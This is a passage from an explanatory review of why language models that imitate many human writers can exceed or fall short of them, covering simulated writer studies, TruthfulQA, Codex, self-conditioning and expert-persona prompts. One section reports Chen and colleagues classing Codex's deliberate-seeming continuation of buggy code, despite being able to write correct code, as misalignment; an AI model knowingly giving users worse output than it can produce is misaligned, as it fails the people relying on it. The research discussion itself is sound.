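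With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, and it solved 52.8% of the test problems under greedy decoding. With a consistent false rule, the figures were 48.8% and 35.5%. Larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, also stayed at about 50% when the errors followed a rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, the model preferred it in 90%. The truth had some advantage over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov can't explain why. Otherwise, how often a consistent rule appeared mattered far more than whether it was true.

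### Specialists and the parameter alpha

A model could still get past a shared misconception if the people who hold it rarely write about the subject. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection". They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters of related facts and gave each writer a separate accuracy, s, for each cluster. Overall, each writer knew either 1% or 10% of the facts. When a fact came up in a paragraph, the writer included it with probability

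p = αs + (1 − α).

The parameter α sets how strictly writers keep to what they know. At α = 1, a writer who knows nothing about a cluster never writes about it. At α = 0, every writer writes down every fact that comes up, true or false. At α = 0.8, a writer includes every fact from a cluster he knows perfectly and 20% of those from a cluster he knows nothing about.

The researchers tested values of α from 0.8 to 1, with a million paragraphs per run. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough writers it came close to 100% even when each writer knew only 1% of the facts. The number of writers matters because at least one of them has to know each fact. If 100 writers each knew a random 1% of the facts, together they would know only 63%.

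It is less clear how much of this success comes from selection. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for shared misconceptions, but the procedure they describe creates false beliefs by random swaps and has no step that makes writers share them. A vote could therefore have removed many of the errors.

Fully shared misconceptions would be a much harder test. Suppose each writer knows some clusters perfectly and nothing about the others, and everyone who doesn't know a fact believes the same falsehood. At 10% coverage and α = 0.8, there would be 18 false statements of a fact for every 10 true ones, so greedy decoding would be wrong every time. The truth would be more common only if α exceeded 0.89, or 0.99 at 1% coverage. By this arithmetic, even if writers mostly write about what they know, the falsehood can still be more common when few of them know each fact.

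In the same example, a model sampling at temperature 1 would give the true answer 10 times in 28, or 36% of the time, more than three times as often as any of the writers.

### When random drawing beats every writer

Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best demonstrator, but their proof doesn't cover these specialists because it assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to act in every situation.

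Abreu and colleagues work out what has to replace that assumption for two writers, a and b. Let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be their expected rewards on question x, and let g(a | x) and g(b | x) be the shares of the text on x that each of them wrote. Theorem 2.1 states that the model can beat both writers at temperature 1 only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. In words, whoever is better on a topic must also tend to be the one who writes more about it, and topics with a wide gap in skill count for more.

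The proof compares the model with one writer at a time. On question x, the model's expected reward minus a's is g(b | x) × (r_b(x) − r_a(x)), because the model departs from a only when it draws on b. The model beats a only if this difference is positive on average, and it beats b only if the equivalent difference for b is also positive on average. Adding these two inequalities gives the theorem.

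For example, take a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer with the opposite record. On a test that is half law and half cryptography, each scores 60%. If each specialist wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the model would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% on both subjects, higher than either specialist's overall score. If each wrote half the text on each subject, the model would score 60%, the same as each specialist. If each wrote 20% of the text on their own subject, it would score 42%.

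The equal case is the one that Zhang and colleagues assumed, and it makes the product in the theorem zero for every question.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the model beats every writer. Suppose the lawyer improves to 80% on cryptography and the cryptographer scores 90% there and still 30% on law. With the same 80% shares, the average product is 0.21, but the model scores 83% and the lawyer 85%. Drawing on the cryptographer for a fifth of its legal answers lowers the model's score more than its advantage on cryptography raises it. The theorem also doesn't limit greedy decoding, which beat every writer in the experiment on independent errors even though they all wrote equally about everything.

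### Questions that no single writer can answer

So far, at least one writer has known the answer to each question. Abreu and colleagues also tested "skill generalization", where answering requires combining facts from different specialists. One writer might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there, but neither knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

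Each writer knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. The researchers trained a larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To teach the format, they also included as many as 80,000 two-step questions with answers, each of which a single specialist could have answered. The test questions needed facts from two different clusters.

With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% of the test questions correctly without writing intermediate steps. It had learned nearly all the single facts, so it was failing to combine them. Always guessing the most common answer of the right kind, such as the most frequent award for a question about awards, would have scored 20%. Rewriting the paragraphs of single facts in varied wording raised the score to 37%, but rephrasing the two-step questions made no difference.

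The score rose above 60% when the model wrote out the linking entity before the answer. This splits a question that no writer can answer into two questions, each of which some writer can answer. As Abreu and colleagues point out, generalization then reduces to selection.

They also give a theoretical reason why more two-step examples should help. A model could memorise each two-step answer, or it could store every single fact once and look up two in a row. Memorising takes one entry per training question, while the double lookup takes one entry per fact plus a fixed overhead for combining them. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should adopt the double lookup when the questions outnumber the facts by more than that overhead. With 80,000 questions and 54,500 facts, the double lookup is simpler unless the overhead exceeds 25,500 entries. But a model that had fully adopted it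 would answer nearly every test question correctly, so the switch should make accuracy jump, whereas accuracy in the experiment rose steadily with the number of examples.

Other experiments help explain the partial success. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models including GPT-4o invented facts about who married whom and where people were born. The models could recall each fact and combine facts when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they did no better than chance on questions about a spouse's birthplace. The training data contained worked two-step questions for only 450 chains of facts, far fewer than the 80,000 questions in the other study.

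According to *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), a transformer that answers without written steps can use a fact as the first or second half of a two-step question only if the fact appeared in that position during training. In a November 2026 experiment, Zhang and Chen (*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, 2026) similarly found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-step questions whose linking entity was missing from the two-step training examples. This would explain the steady rise that Abreu and colleagues saw, since each additional question puts more facts in a usable position.

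Fine-tuning may also have limited their model. Balesni and colleagues found that models could often combine an invented fact with one they had learned in pretraining. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters combined two facts they already knew 51–55% of the time, but only about 30% of the time when the first fact came from ordinary fine-tuning. Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning mainly changes the network's final output, while the model looks up the second fact using the linking entity as represented in its middle layers. A training loss that also corrected those layers raised the 30% figure to 62–71%.

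Much larger models still have the problem. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions from memory with their reasoning mode off, although they had learned every fact involved. They correctly answered at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the facts were in the prompt, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. Pretraining on the writing of many specialists therefore teaches a model their separate facts much more reliably than the conclusions that follow from those facts.

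### Five routes past human performance

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) had already proposed a longer list of ways an imitator could outperform the people it imitates. The first is averaging out noise, since the average of many people's answers has a smaller error than a typical single answer. The second is specialisation, which lets a model answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. These correspond to the experiments on independent errors and on specialists. However, Cunningham's formal model averages numbers, while a language model that answers with names has to pick the most common one.

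Interpolation, the third route, corresponds to the two-step questions. Cunningham illustrates it with a small system of equations. Car prices offer another example. One person knows that a car costs 20,000 with two extras and 16,000 without the first. Another knows that it costs 20,000 with both and 14,000 without the second. If the prices of the extras simply add up, someone who has read both people's writing can work out that the car costs 10,000 without either extra, which neither person could have worked out alone.

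The remaining two routes have no counterpart in the simulated world. A model might have better priors, meaning expectations about which patterns are likely, and so learn a regularity in the data that people missed. Suppose astronomical records contain a cycle that no astronomer has recognised. Cunningham predicts that a model asked where Venus will be on a given date would answer as an astronomer would, mistakes included. If the prompt were instead the start of an observation record, the model might continue it with the correct position. The simulated writers have lists of beliefs but no such expectations. The model in the two-step experiment must favour simple solutions, but the experiment doesn't test whether its preferences are better than a person's.

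Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't state. For example, someone may recognise a persuasive speech but be unable to write one. If a model learns to predict such judgements, developers can search for text that it predicts people would rate highly. Training on human ratings is based on this idea. The simulated writers, however, can recognise only what they could also have written.

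Cunningham also separates four meanings of "superhuman", according to whose errors the model has to match or beat.

| Meaning | The model's error must be no larger than |
|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's error |
| Medium | the error of everyone's averaged answer |
| Strong | the error of the best single person |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever does best on each question |

The medium and strong standards have no fixed order, because a crowd's average can be better or worse than its best member. Noise and specialisation can let a model exceed the first three standards, but Cunningham argues that the super-strong standard requires one of the other routes.

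In the experiments, 100 writers each independently know 20% of the facts, so the chance that nobody knows a given fact is about two in ten billion. The super-strong standard is therefore practically 100%, and a score just above 80% misses it but easily passes the strong standard. A model that learns from truthful specialists can at best match whichever of them knows the answer, except on two-step questions, where it can do better. On those questions, the model beat an informed guess by 14 percentage points without written steps.

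### Who writes the most about a topic

Specialisation works on real text only if knowledgeable people write a large share of the text on their subject. Cunningham thinks they usually do, and gives this as the reason language models work so well. He conjectures that, in his model, if two people wrote answers to every possible question, the computer would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person had studied.

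He names conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as subjects where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 in October 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as fact. People who think astrology is nonsense rarely write descriptions of Virgos, so most of the text answering such questions comes from believers.

A small group can write most of the text on a topic. If 2% of people believed a conspiracy theory and each wrote 100 times as much about it as anyone else, they would write 67% of the text on it. A model trained on this text and sampled at temperature 1 would repeat the theory about two-thirds of the time.

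Cunningham gives plausible examples but no measurements, and Abreu and colleagues chose α instead of estimating it from real writing. No single value of α would fit the whole web. It is probably low for diets and high for organic chemistry, which few outsiders write about.

The simulation also leaves out other features of real writing. Every writer uses the same sentence templates, so the model can use only the topic to favour one writer over another, whereas real writers also differ in vocabulary and style. Each question has a short answer, and the model gets credit only for an exact match, so the results measure how well it recalls facts and are little evidence of skills such as constructing an argument. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", and every correct answer in their world follows from facts that somebody in it already knew.

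## Models that continue buggy code and repeat common misconceptions

In the chess games and the invented world, researchers looked for models that do better than the people they learned from. A model can also do worse than its abilities allow, because bad text is sometimes the most accurate prediction of what comes next. Two papers from 2021 documented this, one for code and the other for everyday facts.

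### Buggy examples in the prompt

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT models further on public code from GitHub. The training objective was still next-token prediction.

The researchers tested Codex on 158 short programming problems from a set called HumanEval. Each problem describes a Python function and comes with automatic tests that check whether a solution works. For 30 of the problems, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One of these should list the planets between two given planets, but it works only if the first planet is nearer the Sun and otherwise returns nothing.

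Before each test problem, the prompt contained three other problems, with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly buggy. Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues plot the gap but don't give the numbers. Adding a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. The models also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

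The mixture of writers can explain these results. Suppose careful programmers wrote 70% of the code in the corpus and left a subtle bug in 10% of their functions, while careless ones wrote the other 30% and left a bug in half of theirs. A model that samples from this mixture at temperature 1 writes a bug 22% of the time. Without changing the model's coding ability, three correct examples in the prompt raise the careful programmers' weight to 93% and lower the bug rate to 13%, while three buggy examples cut their weight to 2% and raise the bug rate to 49%.

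There are two likely reasons why the gap grows with model size. A larger model has learned more of what careful programmers write, so it loses more when it gives them less weight. It is also better at detecting subtle bugs, and a small model that misses the bugs has no reason to lower its estimate of the programmer's skill. The comment shifts weight toward careful programmers only if they are more likely than careless ones to write such a line under three buggy functions, and hardly anyone does.

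Chen and colleagues classify the result as misalignment rather than incompetence. They call a model misaligned if it produces something the user doesn't want even though it can produce what the user wants and can distinguish cases where the user wants one output from cases where the user wants the other. The model's better results after correct examples are good evidence that it meets the first condition. The evidence for the second is weaker, since they assume that fine-tuning could easily teach the model to recognise the instruction. They also think it unlikely that the buggy examples affected the results much by being unusual enough to confuse the model, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common bugs, such as counting one step too far.

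*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) covers a harder case, in which the model has to finish a program whose first part contains a potential bug. Four open models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters solved 41.1–54.9% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt when the first part was correct, and 0.5–3.1% when it was faulty. They solved 3.9–9.3% with no first part, so deleting the faulty code and starting again would have worked better than continuing it.

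Imitation of weak programmers can't explain all of that drop. The model had to repair the bug or work around it to pass the tests, whereas Codex could safely ignore the examples in its prompt. The paper conjectures that the models overlook small changes to familiar code, and that good code rarely shows how to work around a bug.

### A model's own mistakes as evidence

A model's own mistakes can have the same effect as a user's, since they also become part of the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this in much newer models with a deliberately simple task. The prompt listed five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

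The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

Longer runs are less likely to be free of mistakes even if every step is equally reliable. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a run of t steps contains no mistakes with probability pᵗ. This falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues found that later steps were also less reliable than earlier ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong, and accuracy on this measure still fell as the runs went on.

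The decline could come from the length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone lowers their accuracy. Adding errors lowered it further. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models are therefore less affected by length, but size does not remove the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and describe it as a drift towards a personality that makes errors.

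In an ideal mixture of writers sampled at temperature 1, a wrong answer makes later mistakes more likely and a right answer makes them less likely. Over many runs these effects cancel exactly, so average accuracy falls only if something else goes wrong, for example if the network makes more mistakes than the writers it imitates. Suppose the prompt gives 99% of the weight to careful writers, who make one mistake in 1,000 answers, and 1% to careless writers, who make one in five. A single mistake on the first answer raises the careless writers' weight to 67% and the chance of a mistake on the next answer from 0.3% to 13%. A network that adds mistakes of its own will therefore soon produce a history that looks like a careless writer's.

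Qwen3's thinking models did not show the effect. Their developers used reinforcement learning to train them to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models try to complete the task correctly instead of producing a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may be less influenced by the history, since the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context and they don't refer to earlier answers in their new reasoning.

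Some evidence supports the second reason. When the researchers let an ordinary model see only its most recent turns, it also stayed accurate for longer. This works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. Models that were prompted to reason step by step, but hadn't had the special training, still got worse as errors accumulated.

Other remedies did little. Gemma 3 models that checked their previous total at every turn improved at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. A majority vote among parallel samples helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly. One likely reason is that every sample continues the same flawed history, so their errors are correlated.

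Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in agents, which are models that take actions such as searching the web or operating a simulated household. They read annotated records of failed attempts and estimated that about 20% of failures on a general assistance test, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a household test resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because the researchers had to judge whether an agent was repeating an earlier mistake.

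### Compounding error in unfamiliar situations

Long outputs can also go wrong through a problem already known from behavioural cloning, where small errors lead a model into unfamiliar situations in which it makes more errors. For example, a program that learned from good drivers may steer badly once it nears the edge of the lane, and so drift further. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) explain in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that even a language model with very few errors per step can degrade in this way as it reads its own slightly wrong output.

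This compounding error happens because the model has no good examples of what to do next. It has plenty of examples of buggy code, in which more bugs usually follow. Better prediction should therefore reduce compounding error, but it could make a model continue bad code more faithfully. Compounding error and imitation can also occur together. A hundred turns of wrong totals suggest a careless writer, but few people have written such a text, so unfamiliarity may explain part of what Sinha and colleagues measured.

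Cao and colleagues tested whether the problem shrinks as base models grow. They used models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, to continue Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. For each model, they compared the entropy of its output, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, with its average loss on human-written text. The two should be equal if the model's uncertainty is well calibrated. But the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over successive tokens, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising.

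Larger models hardly narrowed the gap between the two numbers for prose. The gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for articles and stories, and −0.3 for code. Cao and colleagues calculate that a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data at an exponent of −0.1. At −0.3, it would take about 2,000 times as much. They suggest that models go wrong when they produce something they saw only once in training, and prose contains more of these rare items than code.

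Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and lowered it too far in the largest models. It also raised the loss on human text, so the tuned models became steadier partly by losing some of the variety of human writing.

### Questions that many people get wrong

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack or what happens if you smash a mirror. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin et al. call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is a likely continuation in the training text. A model that multiplies two large numbers incorrectly makes a different kind of error, because it has failed to learn a pattern.

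An answer is true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as true. The researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative. For a human baseline, one person answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes per question. This person's answers were true 94% of the time, and both true and informative 87% of the time.

The next table gives the results for GPT-3, which was one of the largest language models at the time, under greedy decoding. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

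| GPT-3 model and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative | Share of informative answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| 175 billion, helpful prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |
| 175 billion, harmful prompt | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% | 11% |

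The largest model gave true answers least often. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its closer fit to the training text, including the misconceptions in it. On the mirror question, the smallest model's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest model's was that you get seven years of bad luck. But in the last column, the informative answers were about equally reliable at every size. Most of the decline in this table comes from small models giving more answers that were true but uninformative.

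In a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question, larger models also did worse than smaller ones, and no model did significantly better than random guessing. So evasive answers from small models don't explain the whole trend.

The helpful prompt, which encouraged truthful answers, nearly tripled the share of true answers. Much of this gain came from answers that gave no information. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, although the share of informative answers that were false fell by about 15 percentage points. The prompt therefore shifted the model toward imitating writers who give no information and, to a lesser degree, writers who know the answer.

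### Why voting fails on a shared misconception

A majority vote corrects scattered errors, but here many writers make the same error. Suppose 45% of the writers on a question share one misconception, 40% give the right answer and the other 15% give 15 different wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies answers correctly 40% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, its accuracy rises to 44% because the scattered errors lose weight. At 0.1 it falls to 24%, and greedy decoding always repeats the misconception.

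More training on the same text doesn't help, because the model already matches it. Even weak conditioning can help, though. In this example, the right answer becomes the most probable once the prompt contains something that well-informed writers are more than 1.125 times (45/40) as likely to write as those who hold the misconception. A small change of wording could therefore make greedy decoding always give the right answer instead of always repeating the misconception.

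Real text probably contains many such cases, but *TruthfulQA* can't show how common they are, because Lin and colleagues chose the questions to make models fail. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used the results to write 380 more, which they didn't test. This procedure disadvantages the largest GPT-3 more than any other model, so it could have created the decline with size.

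TruthfulQA includes 380 questions that were not tested on GPT-3 during writing. Scores on these questions suggest that filtering the others against GPT-3 created only part of the drop in truthfulness with model size. GPT-3's average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.330 at the smallest size to 0.209 at the largest over all the questions, and from 0.378 to 0.284 on the untested ones. The largest model did slightly better than the second largest on the untested questions.

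Other checks support the imitation explanation. The researchers didn't use GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family, to choose the questions, but its share of true answers still fell from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. Rewording the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions wasn't the problem.

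### Newer results on *TruthfulQA*

The decline with size did not last. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI's InstructGPT series improved with size on the multiple-choice version, though very slowly. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without that training, the same model showed the earlier decline, which is good evidence that the conditioning, not size, made the difference.

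*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, by using patterns in the answer options. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published a version with one true and one false answer per question, matched in format and length where possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, was probably close to human performance, while all the open models still had room to improve.

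Even this version contains clues to which answer is true. *Judging by the cover*, an analysis of its surface patterns, cuts it from 790 pairs of answers to 476 so that the true answer is hard to guess from wording alone. The ranking of 14 open models stayed largely the same, so the clues probably affect the models' scores more than how they compare with each other.

The benchmark's questions have been public since 2021, and developers may have trained on them or on discussions of them, so a high score today is weak evidence that a model has stopped imitating misconceptions in general. Base models are still prone to imitating them, as Krestnikov's experiments with consistent false rules showed.

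### Truthful personas

If writers who are right about vaccines also tend to be right about mirrors, a model could use that pattern to choose between competing answers. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that truthful sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to predict text from these sources would then form a truthful persona, which it could apply to topics on which it has seen conflicting claims.

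They looked for this persona in Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the open model LLaMA. First, they trained linear probes to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a *TruthfulQA* question would be true, using only the model's internal state before it answered. The best probe reached an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, of about 65%. Probe performance was better than chance overall and in five of the six largest question categories, so topic alone doesn't explain the result. But a probe could also succeed by detecting questions that contain a false assumption.

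Next, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39.0% of the model's answers true before fine-tuning and 74.4% after. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on false answers instead, the share fell to 9.8%. Human graders found smaller changes, with the share rising from 31.7% to 58.0% after training on true answers and falling to 6.7% after training on false ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia brought no improvement. Training on true answers also helped with categories of questions that the researchers had left out of training.

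These results fit a persona that carries over between topics, but part of them has a simpler explanation. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many of the questions rest on a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. A model could improve just by learning to contradict the question. Joshi and colleagues therefore also tested the model on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of true answers there only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on falsehoods lowered it to 30.7%. The evidence is therefore stronger that an untruthful persona transfers than that a truthful one does.

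Joshi and colleagues tested the role of the training text more directly in an artificial experiment. They invented arithmetic operators, gave each one a "true" and a "false" meaning, and trained small transformers on equations labelled with the agent who wrote them. In one corpus, some agents usually used the true meaning of every operator. In the other, each agent was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap. The researchers then had the models continue as an agent who had been truthful about three operators but had never used the fourth. The models gave mostly true answers only if their corpus contained a group of generally truthful agents. Otherwise they tended to copy the most similar agent, who was wrong about the fourth operator.

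Probes also recovered both the true and false answers from the network's internal state. When the model wrote as the least truthful agent, a probe still recovered the true answer with 93% accuracy, compared with 48% for an unrelated answer. When it wrote as the most truthful agent, a probe recovered the false answer with 79% accuracy, compared with 24% for an unrelated answer. The network apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the agent, much as Maia-2 represents the board accurately while playing like a beginner.

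However, the researchers assigned the "true" meanings at random, so the network can only have learned which agents tend to agree. A large group of people with the same false beliefs would form an equally clear persona. The labels also identify the writer, which a model trained on ordinary text has to infer. If generally reliable writers share a misconception, giving them more weight makes the model repeat it more often.

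## Prompts that ask for an expert

Guides to prompting often tell users to begin with a line such as "You are an expert in tax law". This could work if the model imitates a mixture of writers. A prompt that only experts' text would follow should shift the mixture's weight to experts, making the model's answers about as good as theirs. This reasoning applies only if the prompt really does precede expert writing and the model isn't already writing like an expert. Most experiments have instead given a one-line role to a model that post-training had already made a competent assistant.

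### Roles and test scores

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested roles on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They asked Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, which answer it would choose "if you were" a certain person. On average, the model scored highest when playing an expert in the subject, and higher as an expert in a related subject than in an unrelated one. The writer mixture predicts this order. But even the neutral prompts gave the model a role, such as an "average student", so the experiment can't show whether the right role raised the score or the wrong ones lowered it.

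Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, added the missing comparison with prompts that assign no role. They tried 162 roles, including 112 occupations, on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine instruction-tuned models. No role significantly raised accuracy across the models, and some lowered it. Accuracy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher with roles that matched the question's subject than with roles that didn't.

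Choosing the best role separately for each question would have raised accuracy substantially, but Zheng and colleagues found no way to predict that role much better than by picking one at random. Choosing the best of 162 attempts at each question afterwards inevitably produces some gain. If each role independently had a 5% chance of producing the right answer, there would be a 99.98% chance that at least one of the 162 did.

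Changing the role in a prompt affects a model's answers more than rewording the same role does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested 162 personas and 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases on every model and dataset.

Later studies of newer models found small and inconsistent effects. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The expert role improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B with an expert chosen to suit each question, such as an "expert in ancient history", which improved on 37% of the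 tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma 2 27B, given even narrower experts, got worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11%.

On average, only the roles written for each question helped significantly, and the narrower ones helped most. Another model generated these roles from the question. A label such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" indicates which mathematics to use, so some of the gain may come from that hint.

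Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. Some of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers reported the worst of twelve names or six colours, which exaggerates the typical harm, but a drop that large is not chance. A favourite colour is almost unrelated to a writer's skill, so a role line can evidently lower a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to whose answer it predicts.

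Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short description and to 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. The larger drop with longer descriptions fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The Wharton report *Playing Pretend* (2025) also found that expert personas don't improve accuracy on hard multiple-choice science questions.

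### More expert in style

The best-known positive result measured preference rather than accuracy. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph describing the ideal expert for each request and then answer as that expert. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, and preferred the expert version 48.5% of the time and the ordinary version 23% of the time.

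The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words compared with 108. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tried the same method on reasoning problems with known answers, and accuracy rose by 1% on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The two results are compatible, because an answer can read more like an expert's without being right more often.

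The description of an expert can also serve as an outline for the answer, which is useful even without the expert role. When the request was to describe the structure of an atom, GPT-3.5's description of the ideal physicist mentioned electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The answer written with that description explained those forces, which the ordinary answer left out.

Hu and colleagues found that style and accuracy changed in opposite directions when a model was given an expert persona. On MT-Bench, where a language model scores answers out of ten, long expert personas raised the average score by 0.65 for extracting information from text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for mathematics. Asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3, one model correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but counted only nine outcomes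 with a mathematics-expert persona.

Roles are more dependable for changing how a model behaves. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Studies that score only overall quality can hide such differences. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) avoids this by scoring accuracy, clarity and depth of expertise separately, although its judge is again a language model.

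### Roles that lead to more working

A prompt can also raise accuracy by getting the model to write out its working. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT roles to play on twelve sets of reasoning problems. For instance, they told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher, kept its enthusiastic reply in the context, and then asked the question. Accuracy was higher than with the question alone on ten of the twelve.

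The largest gain, from 23.8% to 84.2% accuracy, was on joining the last letters of several words, a task that needs no expertise. When asked directly, the model tended to give only the answer, but in the role of a teacher it went through the words one at a time. The phrase "Let's think step by step", which mentions no expert, raised accuracy to 53.2%. In another task, the model had to keep track of whether a coin was heads up, and was given the role of the coin. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 89.4%, even though coins don't write anything a model could imitate. With the step-by-step phrase it reached 98.8%.

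Written steps help here for the same reason they helped with the two-step questions, where the model could use the linking entity once it had written it down. The phrase might also make the model imitate textbook authors more, since they show their working more often than people who guess. But the extra steps would help the model even if the mixture of writers stayed the same.

ChatGPT already wrote out steps on most mathematics problems without being told to, so the phrase added little, but the teacher role still helped. The next table compares several roles on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options, and SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems.

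| Prompt | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 53.9% | 76.3% |
| Maths teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
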